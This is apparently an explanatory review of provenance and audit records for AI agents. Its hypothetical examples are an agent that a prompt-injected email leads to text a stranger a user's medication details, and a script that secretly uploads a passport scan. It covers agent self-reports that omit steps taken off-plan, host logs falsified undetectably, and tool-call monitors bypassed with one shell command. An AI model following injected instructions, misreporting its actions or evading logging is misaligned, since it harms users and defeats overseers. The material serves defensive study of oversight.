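| 6, the clinic's letter | 9 | Her medication |

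Of the three formats, only the graph connects the letter to the text sent to the stranger. Starting from the text, the user can trace back to the letter, the search that found it, and the email that prompted the search. The trail then continues to her own request, because the agent opened the email while working for her. The arrows alone therefore don't show that the instruction to send the text came from the email and not from her.

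Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping two separate structures. One records who passed authority to whom, as the call tree roughly does, and the other records where content came from and where it went. A mailbox belongs in both because the agent is allowed to read it and strangers can write to it.

Software can sometimes reconstruct a data-flow graph afterwards. *AgentTrails* (2026) rebuilds the dependencies between an agent's steps from a time-ordered log, and finds patterns in scientific agents' work that are not visible in the raw log. The work is early, and nobody has yet built a set of correct graphs to compare its results with.

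### What a provenance record has to store

A provenance record links each action to the request, inputs and earlier actions it came from. A record for the text to the stranger might look like this, in a format invented for the example.

```json
{"task": "dinner-1",
 "call": 9,
 "parent": "main-agent-step-8",
 "time": "18:05:34",
 "acting": "her agent, session 7",
 "authorising": "her account",
 "tool": "send message",
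 "inputs": [
   {"from_call": 3, "used_for": "recipient"},
   {"from_call": 6, "used_for": "text"}]}
```

The task identifier distinguishes the dinner from anything else the agent does that evening. The parent link places the call in the tree. The record needs separate fields for the acting and authorising identities because the program that acts is not the person whose permission it uses. With sub-agents, there may be several programs in between. The host can fill in all of these fields as it carries out the call, if the sub-agents pass their identifiers back, but it can't fill in the inputs as directly.

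Nian and colleagues show that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the record cannot settle whether anyone broke the rule. Suppose her rule is that no message may contain anything from her health files unless she approves it. If the log doesn't record inputs, whether the text to the stranger broke that rule is "undecidable", even if the log holds a million other calls. Checking the rule also requires an entry for her approval. They concede that the result isn't deep, but it matters for design because the choice of fields determines which questions a history can answer.

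Even the easier fields are often missing. In their review, Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. The reviewers call the rest an attribution gap, where calls carry valid credentials and look legitimate but nobody can trace them to a task that a human authorised.

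The web standards body W3C has a standard vocabulary for such records, called PROV. It includes relations such as "used", "was derived from" and "acted on behalf of". In the dinner example, the sub-agent acted on behalf of the main agent, which acted on behalf of the woman.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends PROV to nine relations and discusses how to establish that each one holds. The host can log that opening the letter produced a certain text. Whether a later step depended on that text must always be inferred, because a log can't show what the agent would have done without it. Agents can also declare links, for example by citing a source, but the survey ranks these declarations as the weakest evidence.

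The survey deliberately leaves "came after" out of its relations. For example, the text to her friends also came after the agent opened the letter, but it contains nothing from the letter.

### When everything counts as an input

Anything a model has read during a task, from the user's request to a clinic's letter, can influence its next tool call, and nothing in the call shows what influenced it.

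The cautious solution comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that attaches labels to data and makes the labels travel with it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual rule for agents. If a model produces *z* after reading *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

where ⊔ combines the two labels into one at least as strict as either. If a label is the set of people who may read something, ⊔ keeps only the people who appear in both sets. Suppose the woman and her guests may read the dinner entry, while only she and her clinic may read the letter. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes gets a label that permits one reader, the woman herself. The text that tells her friends about Saturday then breaks the rule, although it contains only a time and a day.

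False links add up quickly under this rule. Each call may depend on every call before it, so *n* calls produce *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links. The dinner's nine calls produce 36, of which only 12 are real, and the refund task's 120 calls would produce 7,140. If a history displayed them all, the woman would learn only that each step might have depended on any earlier one.

Security researchers call the spread of strict labels "label creep". Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured it in a simulation with no language model. They generated thousands of random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, shared the calls out among agents, and marked some calls as sources of sensitive data. An agent that came into contact with a sensitive label kept it for the rest of the task. Their measure of the damage was

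loss = calls that introduce or run under a sensitive label / all calls

In the dinner example, if the clinic's letter is the only sensitive source, calls 6 to 9 count and the loss is 4/9, or 44%. If the agent had texted the guests before opening the letter, that text would not have counted.

The arrangement of the agents made some difference. With four sensitive calls in a task of 20 calls, a design in which a central agent relays everything marked about 5 percentage points more calls than the best possible layout. Designs with more direct links between agents did better, as did designs that confined the sensitive calls to a few agents, but no layout eliminated the problem. Because the simulation measured how labels spread under strict rules, and not how often private information spreads, these figures don't show how many of the marks would be false alarms in a real agent.

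### Narrowing the marks

*Kairos* (2026), a security system for agents, describes tracking individual values through a language model as an open problem. Researchers have found several ways to work around it.

One approach is to keep the model from reading the risky text at all. Kolluri and colleagues describe two research systems, CaMeL and FIDES, that put untrusted results into variables. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool, or to a second, isolated model, without seeing its contents. In the dinner example, the planning model would never have read the false note and would have had no reason to look for her medication. This should also help the history, because ordinary software moves the variables and can log exactly where each one went.

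It works less well when the task depends on what the text says. CaMeL cannot change its plan in response to results it receives along the way. FIDES lets the agent read the text, but then applies strict labels to the agent's later actions. Such systems have completed up to 30% fewer tasks than unprotected agents on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Kolluri and colleagues object that this comparison assumes the unprotected agent has a human on hand to approve any number of its actions, which seems a fair point.

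The paper's own agent, Prudentia, can ask the user to vouch for an untrusted document before reading it. If an email lists ten things to do, the user answers one prompt instead of ten. The existing designs needed up to 1.9 times as many human decisions as Prudentia. But the woman might well vouch for an email that looks like a note from her restaurant. The agent would then trust the injected instruction and could send the text to the stranger without asking her again.

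*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps the cautious labels but adds a check whenever the agent tries to send something out. A separate language model receives only the proposed message and the sensitive records that might be involved. It would find nothing from the clinic's letter in "dinner is now on Saturday at eight". It should recognise the two drugs in the text to the stranger, even though the agent described them without naming them. A search for matching words would miss them. Ordinary code triggers the check, so the main agent cannot skip it, but the separate model can still be wrong.

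Neither this comparison nor a search for copied words would explain why the agent looked in her files in the first place. The email caused that search, but no private information passed from one to the other. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present an auditing tool, NeuroTaint, that treats influence of this kind separately. It works on the log of a finished run:

1. It builds a graph of where each piece of outside content entered the agent's context, and which tools and stored memories it passed through.
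2. For each sensitive action, it compares the action's inputs with the earlier content, by wording and by meaning. This could connect the letter to the text.
3. If it finds no match, it removes the suspect content or replaces it with something neutral, and asks whether the agent would still have taken the action. This could connect the email to the file search.

The graph also persists between sessions. Suppose the agent had saved "the restaurant needs a medication list" in its long-term memory and sent the text a week later. The later session's log would not contain the email, so NeuroTaint would need the stored graph to find it.

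On a benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. The gap probably exaggerates NeuroTaint's advantage, because Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the kinds of flow their tool looks for, and FIDES is designed to block actions rather than explain them afterwards. A list of links with one in thirteen wrong would still be far more useful to the woman than a list of 36 possible links for nine calls.

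*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests graded labels, which estimate how much information about each source an output contains. The text to her friends might then have a weak label for the clinic's letter, and the text to the stranger a strong one. This would suit a history well, since the screen could show the strong links first. But the designer would still have to decide which parts of the model's context get their own label, which the paper lists as an unsolved problem.

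### Influence and permission

Even a perfect graph of influences would not show which actions the woman had authorised. Both texts depended on something the agent had read, since it took the guests from her calendar and the stranger's number from the email. But her instruction to "tell the guests" covers only her friends, not a kitchen.

Some security tools try to identify what caused an agent's action. *AttriGuard* (2026) separates tool calls that the user's task justifies from those that outside content has driven beyond what the task warrants. It tests whether the agent still makes a call when outside content has less control over the agent.

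Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested how well an action's causes show whether the user permitted it. They built 24 cases around actions such as paying Alice. In one version, the user's request included her account number. In another, the agent looked it up with a legitimate tool. The payment and the user's permission were the same in both. They scored each action by how much of its support came from the user and how much from outside content, as some existing defences do. In all 24 cases, looking up the information made the innocent action seem more like an attack.

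A third version sent the money to someone else, which the user had not authorised. Those actions scored as more attack-like overall than the matching authorised ones, so the score does reflect authorisation to some extent. But on average, changing where the number came from, which was harmless, moved the score more than changing the recipient.

The confusion also affected AttriGuard's decisions. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Its final check was stricter with unauthorised actions, but 57.5% of them never reached it because an earlier, automatic stage had already let them through. AttriGuard did better in live runs where outside text contradicted the user, cutting the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%. These percentages come from only 24 constructed cases, so they are weak evidence about everyday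 use. The underlying distinction doesn't depend on the sample, because an agent that may look things up will always act on information its user never gave it.

A history should therefore list the request that covers an action separately from the content the action used. For the text to her friends, the request would be "tell the guests" and the content would be the calendar and the booking page. For the text to the stranger, the request would be blank, which is a much better warning than a long list of influences. But somebody or something has to judge whether a request covers an action. That is easy with "tell the guests", but if she had asked the agent to "sort out the dinner", she might have wanted it to text the restaurant.

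### Who the other services think is acting

Arranging the dinner also leaves traces outside her phone. Her mail and messages may pass through other companies' servers, and what those companies can record depends on how the agent identifies itself.

If the agent uses her login, the messaging company sees only her. Its record shows that she texted a stranger about her medication at 18:05:34, and nothing in it supports her if she denies it. Someone who regrets a message could also blame an agent that had nothing to do with it. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, finds the same problem when an agent replays an access token issued to its user. The service receives a valid credential but loses the accountability such tokens were meant to provide.

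The review describes an alternative called an on-behalf-of token:

1. The agent sends the authorisation server its own credential together with the user's token.
2. The server issues a new token with separate fields for the user ("sub", for subject) and the agent ("act", for actor).
3. The agent presents the new token to the messaging service, which can check and log both names.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the user sign the delegation. Her ID token identifies her, and an agent-ID token describes the agent. A third token, which she signs, refers to the other two, lists what the agent may do and sets conditions such as an expiry time. Unlike a shared login, the three tokens give a service that checks them evidence that she knowingly gave this agent these powers.

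An agent's name may still not show which job led to an action, because one person can have the same assistant working on several jobs at once. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for single instances, such as one chat session. If the messaging company's log included such an identifier, the woman could match the text to the dinner rather than the refund.

The people an agent contacts also have an interest in knowing who is behind it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses linking an agent's actions to a legal identity, for example by tagging its internet phone calls with the person who controls it. The tag could show everyone that a real person is responsible, but reveal who that is only to people entitled to know, such as in a legal case.

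All of these schemes help establish which software acted and for whom, but they do much less to trace the action back to the email. The text to the stranger would carry a valid token naming the right user and agent, because prompt injection uses the user's real authority instead of forging it. As Surapani and colleagues put it, the attacker in effect starts the action, using the user's authority.

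If the delegation token had allowed messages only to the three guests, the messaging service could have refused to send the text to any other number. But the woman never listed her guests, so the agent had to find them in her calendar. The software would have had to turn "the guests" into three names after the agent opened the calendar and before it opened the email.

### What the agent says about itself

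The easiest way to find out why the agent texted a stranger would be to read its explanation. Agents usually finish with a report, and many also write out some of their reasoning as they work.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the logs of their tool calls in 5,851 sessions recorded from real developers. A report mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

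Summaries are partly meant to leave things out, and few developers want to hear about every file an agent opened. More worryingly, the reports were equally thin whether or not a human later had to correct the work, so a reader can't treat a sparse report as a warning. The further an agent departed from its original plan, the more closely its report resembled that plan. For example, "Dinner is on Saturday at eight and the guests know" matches the plan but omits the text to the stranger, which the plan never included.

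The study doesn't establish how often agents' reports are false. The researchers had a language model judge whether the logs supported the agents' claims, but the model disagreed with a human coder on 44 of 99 claims, so they drew no conclusion from its judgments. They also studied only coding agents, whose users can inspect the finished code, whereas someone who asks an agent to arrange a dinner may have only the report.

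Written reasoning comes closer to the moment of decision, but it is still text that the model produced and, as Wang and colleagues point out, not an observation of the computation behind an action. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory that it never mentions. Wang and colleagues accept stated reasons as evidence only if the record labels them as the agent's own claims and someone tests them, for instance by rerunning the task without the supposed cause. There may also be little to test, since only 11.5% of the coding sessions contained any separate reasoning. Half of those passages were no more than about 40 characters long, which suggests that the researchers were seeing summaries.

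An agent can also report its sources in a more structured way. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) adds fields to each tool, and the agent must use them to state where every input came from and whether it copied the value, derived it or made it up. The software removes these fields before it runs the tool. For the text to the stranger, an honest agent would list the number as copied from the email and the wording as derived from the clinic's letter. These entries would supply the link that is missing from the call tree.

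But the agent fills in these fields itself, as an assistant does with Android's interaction type, and an injected instruction could change what it writes. Agent-Sentry therefore also compares each action with patterns from earlier legitimate runs, checks sensitive values against a list of known ones, and sends unclear cases to another language model. In tests it blocked 94.3% of successful injections and let through about 95% of legitimate runs.

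The agent's stated reason would help the woman most if it appeared next to the logged facts, clearly marked as the agent's own statement. If she read "the restaurant asked for this" beside a phone number that isn't the restaurant's, she would know which email to open.

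## Whether the record is complete and can be trusted

If the text to the stranger had never reached the log, the woman could not have used the call tree or the data-flow graph to trace it to the email behind it. The argument for phone-style histories assumes that every access passes through a mediation point. Phones come close to meeting this condition for the camera and microphone. Agents often fall well short, because a single tool call can start a program that opens files and contacts servers without making any further tool calls.

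### What mediation gives a phone's owner

Android, not the voice recorder, logs the microphone use at 14:02, and the recorder has no ordinary way to avoid the entry.

An access record can have two useful properties. It is complete if every access of the kind it covers has an entry, and independent if the party it describes can neither write nor change it. A record can have one property without the other. For example, an honest app's log of its own accesses may be complete but isn't independent, while a security camera over one of a shop's two doors is independent but misses anyone who uses the other door.

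The underlying rule, which security engineers call complete mediation, is that the system checks every attempt at the moment of use, even if the program passed an earlier check. Surapani and colleagues apply this rule to agents by calling for a control outside the model that checks every tool call and can refuse it. They don't accept instructions in the model's prompt as a substitute. Several research systems enforce the rule for particular set-ups, but the reviewers found no standard that ensures it in every agent framework.

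Even on phones, the record has gaps. Android exempts some system software from its indicators, including the wake-word detector. An app can also get sensitive information in ways the record doesn't show. For example, Android lets apps read the motion sensors without a prompt, and software can often tell from the readings whether the phone's owner is walking or driving. The location timeline has no entry for this because the app never requested the location. Spyware that controls the operating system can also suppress the indicators.

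### One command, four places to log it

Suppose the airline wants all the receipts for the cancelled flight in one file. The agent finds a script online, a short program that merges PDFs, and runs it with one shell command:

```
python3 merge_receipts.py
```

The script merges the receipts as advertised, but it also opens the passport scan and uploads it to a stranger's server. Software in four places could log some of these actions.

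The first is the agent program, or host. It can record the most about the task, including the woman's request, the model's messages, the exact command and whatever the script prints, perhaps "Merged 6 files". But once the script starts, the host only waits for it to finish, and neither the opening of the scan nor the upload passes through the host. The host's log is also the easiest to alter. If it is an ordinary file in the user's folders, the script may be able to edit it, because the script usually runs with the same rights as the agent.

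*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the host wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the host. The other three kept a log that only allows additions, but the host wrote that too. A language model made these judgements from the source code. A second model, from another company, agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave the remaining framework partial credit where the first had given none.

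A gateway is a separate program that an agent's tool calls pass through. Surapani and colleagues recommend that an audit log include the user's task, the chain of delegation, the tool's inputs and results, the decision to allow or refuse the call, and links to earlier steps. A gateway can record much of this, including refusals. If the gateway runs under a separate account or on another computer, the agent can't edit the gateway's log.

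For the script, though, a gateway would log the same command as the host and miss the upload, because the upload is not a tool call. A gateway works much better with a mail connector, as long as the connector is the agent's only way into the mailbox. An agent that can also open the mailbox in a browser can bypass the connector's log. The gateway's operator can also alter its records, and for a private user, that operator may well be the company that made the agent.

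The script's behaviour first becomes visible in the operating system, which can log that Python started, opened the passport scan and connected to an outside address. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a single shell command is enough to escape monitoring inside the agent program. But the operating system has no record of what the user wanted, so it would log a connection to the airline in much the same way as one to the stranger.

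The monitoring tool AgentSight captures the messages between an agent and its model, and separately logs processes, files and connections on the computer. It links the two records by which process started which, by closeness in time, and by matching details such as filenames. In one test, a web page tricked a coding agent into sending a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37 and connected the page to the upload, and a second language model flagged the sequence as an attack. Across three programming tasks, the monitoring slowed the agent by an average of 2.9%, though each measurement comes from only three runs.

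In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much checks on tool calls miss. They built 190 short coding sessions, 114 of which contained a rule violation. The forbidden action was sometimes visible in a tool call and sometimes hidden in a script or an innocent-looking file. Their system, also called ActPlane, monitors from inside the operating system and detected 77.2% of the violations. Three systems that check tool calls detected between 34% and 40% and handled almost none of the best-hidden cases correctly. ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% and a much heavier job, building the Linux kernel, by up to 8.4%.

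ActPlane's misses came largely from rules that a language model had written too narrowly, and a single rewrite of those rules raised detection to 94.7%. The operating system is a good place to observe from, but someone still has to tell the software what to look for. ActPlane does not inspect the contents of files, and it cannot help if an attacker controls the kernel. An operating system can also log only what happens on its own computer. If the agent runs in a company's cloud, the woman's phone records little more than a connection to that company.

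The remote service is the last of the four. The stranger's server has the best evidence of the upload, including the file itself, but she can't ask to see it. Her mail provider is more helpful because it can record every message that leaves her account, even if the agent program crashes during the task. But it can record only what happens on its own service, and its activity page may attribute the agent's actions to her.

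| Where the log is | What it can show about the script | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program | The request, the command and the printed result | The passport scan and the upload | The developer, and often the agent or the script |
| Tool gateway | The command and the printed result | The passport scan and the upload | The gateway's operator |
| Operating system | The program, the files it opened and the address it contacted | The purpose, and usually the content of the upload | An administrator, or malware that controls the system |
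| Remote service | The upload, as the receiving server saw it | Everything on her computer | The service's operator |

Nian and colleagues propose two measures that put numbers on these differences. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that have any entry at all. Fidelity is the average share of the necessary details that those entries contain. Suppose the relevant actions are starting the script, opening the scan and uploading it. The host's log has an entry for one of the three, so

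coverage = 1/3 ≈ 33%

The operating system's log has all three, so its coverage is 100%. If it has every detail it needs for the first two actions, but only the time and destination of the upload and not its content, then

fidelity = (1 + 1 + 2/3) / 3 ≈ 89%

The denominator of the first measure is the number of actions that really happened, and nobody can get that number from the log under test. With only the host's log, the woman would count one action out of one and conclude that the record was perfect.

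### A small hash chain

Engineers usually make a log trustworthy by making it tamper-evident, so that later changes show. A common method is a hash chain. The software calculates a digest, a short number, from each entry together with the digest of the entry before it. If *h* is the digest function, then

digest(*i*) = *h*(digest(*i* − 1), entry(*i*))

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose digests are so long that nobody can find a different entry with the same digest. A toy version can show the principle, with a number standing for the content of each entry. To get an entry's digest, we multiply the previous digest by 10, add the content number, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. For the first entry, we use 0 as the previous digest.

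| Entry | Content number | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched mail | 21 | 10 × 0 + 21 = 21 | 21 |
| Ran merge_receipts.py | 58 | 10 × 21 + 58 = 268 | 74 |
| Sent refund form | 34 | 10 × 74 + 34 = 774 | 95 |

Suppose someone later changes the second entry to "Opened receipts", which has the content number 63. Its digest should now be 79, but the log still has 74, so the change is detectable. The forger can replace 74 with 79, but then the third digest should be 48 instead of 95. To hide the edit, the forger has to recalculate every digest from the second entry on.

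Someone who controls the whole log can do that, so the protection depends on keeping a copy of the latest digest somewhere the forger can't reach. If the woman's phone stored 95 that evening, a log that ends in 48 the next morning can't be the same log. The copy also makes it possible to detect whether someone has cut entries off the end, since the shortened chain would still be valid on its own.

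If the host never logged the script, the refund form would come straight after the mail search, and its digest would be the remainder of 10 × 21 + 34 = 244, which is 50. The chain would be 21, 50 and would pass every check. A saved copy of the last digest wouldn't reveal the omission, because the copy would also be 50. The checks would also miss an entry that was false when it was written. If the host had originally written "Opened receipts", the digests 21, 79 and 48 would have been correct from the start.

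Dai and colleagues confirmed this on a real coding agent, Aider. They gave it a hash-chained record and changed the program to falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Digital signatures have one advantage over hash chains, which is that an outsider can check whose key signed an entry. Nian and colleagues rank signed records above hash-chained ones, followed by logs that only allow additions and then logs with no protection. But a signature added later protects the log only from that point on, because someone may have edited it earlier. Surapani and colleagues add that a signature can prove that someone's key authorised a task, but not that the person intended the particular action the agent took.

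### Two working systems and their cost in delay

Protecting a log takes time, and an agent that paused noticeably at every call would be unpleasant to use. Two groups have built systems that suggest the delay is small.

Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, a checkpoint between the model's choice of a tool and the tool itself. For each call, Aegis takes these steps:

1. It extracts the text from the call's inputs.
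2. It scans that text for signs of risk and applies the operator's rules.
3. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide.
4. It adds a signed, hash-chained entry with the tool, the inputs, the decision and any result.

Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls. The delay stayed under 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and under 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. At the median, Aegis would add about one second to the refund task's 120 calls, which already take ten minutes. Aegis works with 14 agent frameworks. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

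Those results are good evidence that the delay is tolerable, but weaker evidence about security. The researchers who tested the tool also built it, and they acknowledge that the results need independent replication. They also haven't audited a deployed agent from start to finish. The script would be a hard case for Aegis, because the text of the command mentions neither the passport scan nor the server.

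The paper's evidence that ordinary agents are unprepared for audits is more indirect. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These are security weaknesses, not missing log entries, but it is reasonable to doubt records from a program that an attacker can easily take over.

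Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their own hardware. The paper presents PunkGo, a program that keeps such a record. Zhang calls PunkGo a kernel, but it runs as an ordinary process on top of the operating system. An agent submits each action as one of four types: observe, create, mutate or execute. PunkGo checks that the agent may act on that target and has enough of its activity budget left, then adds the action to the log and returns a receipt. The user can also require approval for certain actions.

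PunkGo arranges its digests in a Merkle tree instead of a chain. It combines the digests of neighbouring entries in pairs, then does the same with the results until a single digest remains at the top. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, it supplies only about one digest per level, which for 10,000 entries is 14 digests of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. With a plain chain, a checker would have to go through the entries one by one.

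In tests on a desktop computer, PunkGo's median delay was about 0.7 milliseconds for an observation and 1.3 for the other types. These delays are not directly comparable with those of Aegis, which also scans each call and sends it over a network. PunkGo handled roughly 400 actions a second, far more than a personal agent needs. Producing a proof from a log of 10,000 entries took 19 milliseconds, but the software slows as the log grows because it loads every digest first. When Zhang bypassed PunkGo and changed the third of five stored events, the proof for that event failed, as it should.

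PunkGo itself doesn't run anything. The agent runs the script, then submits digests of the input and output and a code that shows whether the script finished normally. PunkGo checks that these are in the right format, but not that they are true. An agent that could act without submitting anything would leave no entry, so the record would be incomplete. Zhang compares this with the public logs of website certificates, which record an issuer's claims without confirming that they are true, and suggests checking agents' claims against operating-system traces in future.

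PunkGo also leaves out refused attempts, as Android's assistant history appears to. In one test, it received 20 actions and logged 15, omitting the five that exceeded the agent's permissions. Zhang reasons that the activity budget already limits how often an agent can probe its boundaries, but the user still can't tell from the log whether the agent tried to exceed its permissions.

Finally, PunkGo can't protect the log from someone with full control of the computer, who can change the stored entries and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer, that person is usually the owner. The record can help the woman check on her agent, but an airline disputing her account could say she might have rewritten the log. She could counter this objection if an outside party had stored the top digest at the time.

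### A second writer

The remedy for false or missing entries is a second record from a party that the agent doesn't control. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a follow-up to Nian and colleagues' work, proves why one record isn't enough. Imagine an agent that must get approval for every email, and two possible versions of March:

- The agent sends two emails, both with approval, and logs both.
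- The agent sends the same two emails and a third without approval, which it leaves out of its log.

The log is identical in both versions, although the agent followed the rule in one and broke it in the other. Anyone who reads only that log must reach the same verdict on both, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't help, because the signatures are valid in both versions. The proof assumes that the second writer records accurately and is beyond the agent's control, so it shows what an auditor needs but not how easy that is to get.

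Zhao works through a hypothetical case of this kind. A company's agent log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway lists four. The log's signatures and hash chain are valid. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its logged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Comparing the two records can't determine which happened, but it shows that something is missing and suggests where to look next, such as the gateway's record of which program sent the email.

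Dai and colleagues tested the idea on real agent runs. Their second record, a ledger outside the host, contained the messages between the host and the model and the processes that the agent started. When they compared the two records, they counted anything only in the ledger as an omission and anything only in the host's record as a fabrication. In one set of runs, with rules they had fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. In a second set, with records in five formats, it caught 109 of 115.

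Careful reading worked much less well than the ledger. Without the ledger, one language model identified 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of untouched ones. Another caught 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Groups of three people, voting by majority, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. The altered records looked orderly, and a missing entry leaves no visible sign.

The ledger also revealed a gap that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several together, the program rejected the whole reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, 19 of 28 records lacked tool calls that the model had requested. The rejected calls never ran, so these records were not missing any actions, but a reader would not have known that the model had requested the calls. The researchers found that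 33 of the 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

A private user is unlikely to run her own ledger, but the model provider receives the context for every step and returns the model's tool calls. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the provider's stored copies matched the ledger byte for byte. If a different company makes the agent, the provider could act as the second writer. Its records still couldn't show what the script did after it started, so the user would also need the operating system's log.

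### A record that states its own gaps

A partial record can still be useful. Zhao points out that proving a violation takes much less evidence than ruling one out. One reliable log entry is enough to prove that the agent uploaded the passport scan, even if half of the log is missing. But proving that the agent never uploaded anything private requires a record that covers every route it could have used.

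A partial record is safe to use if readers can see what it doesn't cover. Some gaps are easy to reveal by numbering entries. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording teams of agents, uses separate programs to watch five points, including tool calls and messages between agents, and to number the entries on each channel. If the numbers run 41, 42, 44, entry 43 is missing.

Entries can go missing even when no one is dishonest. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that when two writers added to the same log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared without warning. With eight writers, 31.32% did. An agent with several sub-agents could lose entries this way. If the software numbered each entry before writing it, most of the losses would at least be detectable.

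Numbering cannot reveal an action that never went through a numbered channel. The script's upload would receive no number, so the sequence would look unbroken. *HANSARD* lists unwatched channels as a remaining assumption. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes linking the records of a task so that an auditor can tell which ones are missing. It makes the more optimistic claim that the surviving records still set reliable limits on what the agent did. That can be true only for actions that passed through the system.

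Nian and colleagues point out that when a log contains no approval step, the reader can't tell whether nobody asked for approval or the software failed to record it. They suggest that the software mark the beginning and end of each phase, but they consider the problem open. They also ask developers to publish a short "Auditability Card" that covers, among other things, what happens when logs are missing. For Aegis, they answer that there is no built-in way to recover them.

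Zhao's "undecidable" verdict is a good model for wording an access history because it names the record that would settle the question. In the refund task, the entry could read, "Ran merge_receipts.py at 14:27. Files it opened and sites it contacted: not recorded." The host can write this accurately without access to the operating system, because it can detect that it started a program whose actions it doesn't log. The woman still wouldn't know about the passport scan, but she would know that "Merged 6 files" might leave out some of what the program did.

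## Whether people notice, understand and act on the record

An entry that reads "Files it opened: not recorded" helps only someone who sees it. The last premise of the transfer argument is that people notice the indicator or consult the history, and can do something about what they find. Noticing, understanding and acting have to happen in that order, so the losses multiply:

share who act = share who notice × share of noticers who understand × share of those who then act

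If only one person in twenty notices a signal, at most one in twenty can act on it, even if the signal is clear and the remedy is easy.

Researchers have measured whether people notice, understand and act on access information on phones and laptops. Applying their results to agents takes some guesswork, because people may watch a program that can spend their money more closely than they watch a weather app.

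### Noticing a light or a dot

*Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested the webcam light on 98 people, who thought the experiment was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Each spent 10 to 15 minutes at a laptop reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk. The webcam recorded them for ten seconds with its blue light on, once during this task and again while they answered a test on paper in front of the laptop.

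Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything unexpected had happened. Of the 98 participants, 27 mentioned the light or the webcam for the computer task, and none did for the paper test. When participants chose from a list of possible events, 44 picked the light for the computer task and five for the paper test. A list can help people remember what they saw, but it can also lead them to guess, so the true figure for the computer task may lie between 27 and 44.

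Of the 94 people who allowed their webcam recordings to be used, 46 looked at the camera during the computer task, which seems to support the higher figure. But the camera filmed only while the light was on, so the recordings don't show how often people look at the camera when the light is off.

The dot that a phone shows when an app uses the camera or microphone did much worse. Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators*, gave 122 Android users four short tasks in realistic simulations of popular apps. Two tasks, taking a picture and making a voice call, gave the app an obvious reason to use the camera or microphone. In the other two, posting a tweet and playing a song, the app used them secretly. Each participant saw the dot in one task of each kind.

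With the dot on the screen, 6 of the 120 people in the final analysis noticed the secret use. When the use was obvious, 100 noticed it with the dot and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had excluded two people who reported secret use when no dot was showing, so one or two of the six may also have been guessing. The 114 who missed the secret use then looked at still pictures of the task, including one with the dot, and only ten picked the right one.

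The simulation was artificial, and the participants were busy following instructions. But they had read about Android's new privacy features and tried them shortly beforehand, which most phone owners never do. Daily experience didn't help much either, since only 4 of the 33 people who regularly used Android 12 or later noticed.

A dot that 5% of people notice may still expose an app that misbehaves often. If each access gives the owner a fresh 5% chance, the chance of noticing at least one of *n* accesses is

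1 − 0.95^*n*

The chance of noticing the dot at least once passes 50% at 14 accesses and 90% at 45. The formula overstates this chance, because someone who has missed the dot once will probably miss it again. Even so, an app that listens every day has some risk of discovery, whereas an agent can do harm by texting a stranger once, which gives the user only one chance to notice.

Both research groups also tried a more conspicuous signal. Portnoff and colleagues filled the screen with a see-through red camera symbol, which blinked for three seconds, then shrank into a corner. Guerra and colleagues used a pop-up message that named the app, with red bands pulsing at the edges of the screen. The pop-up disappeared by itself after five seconds.

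| Situation | Noticed the standard signal | Noticed the larger signal |
|---|---|---|
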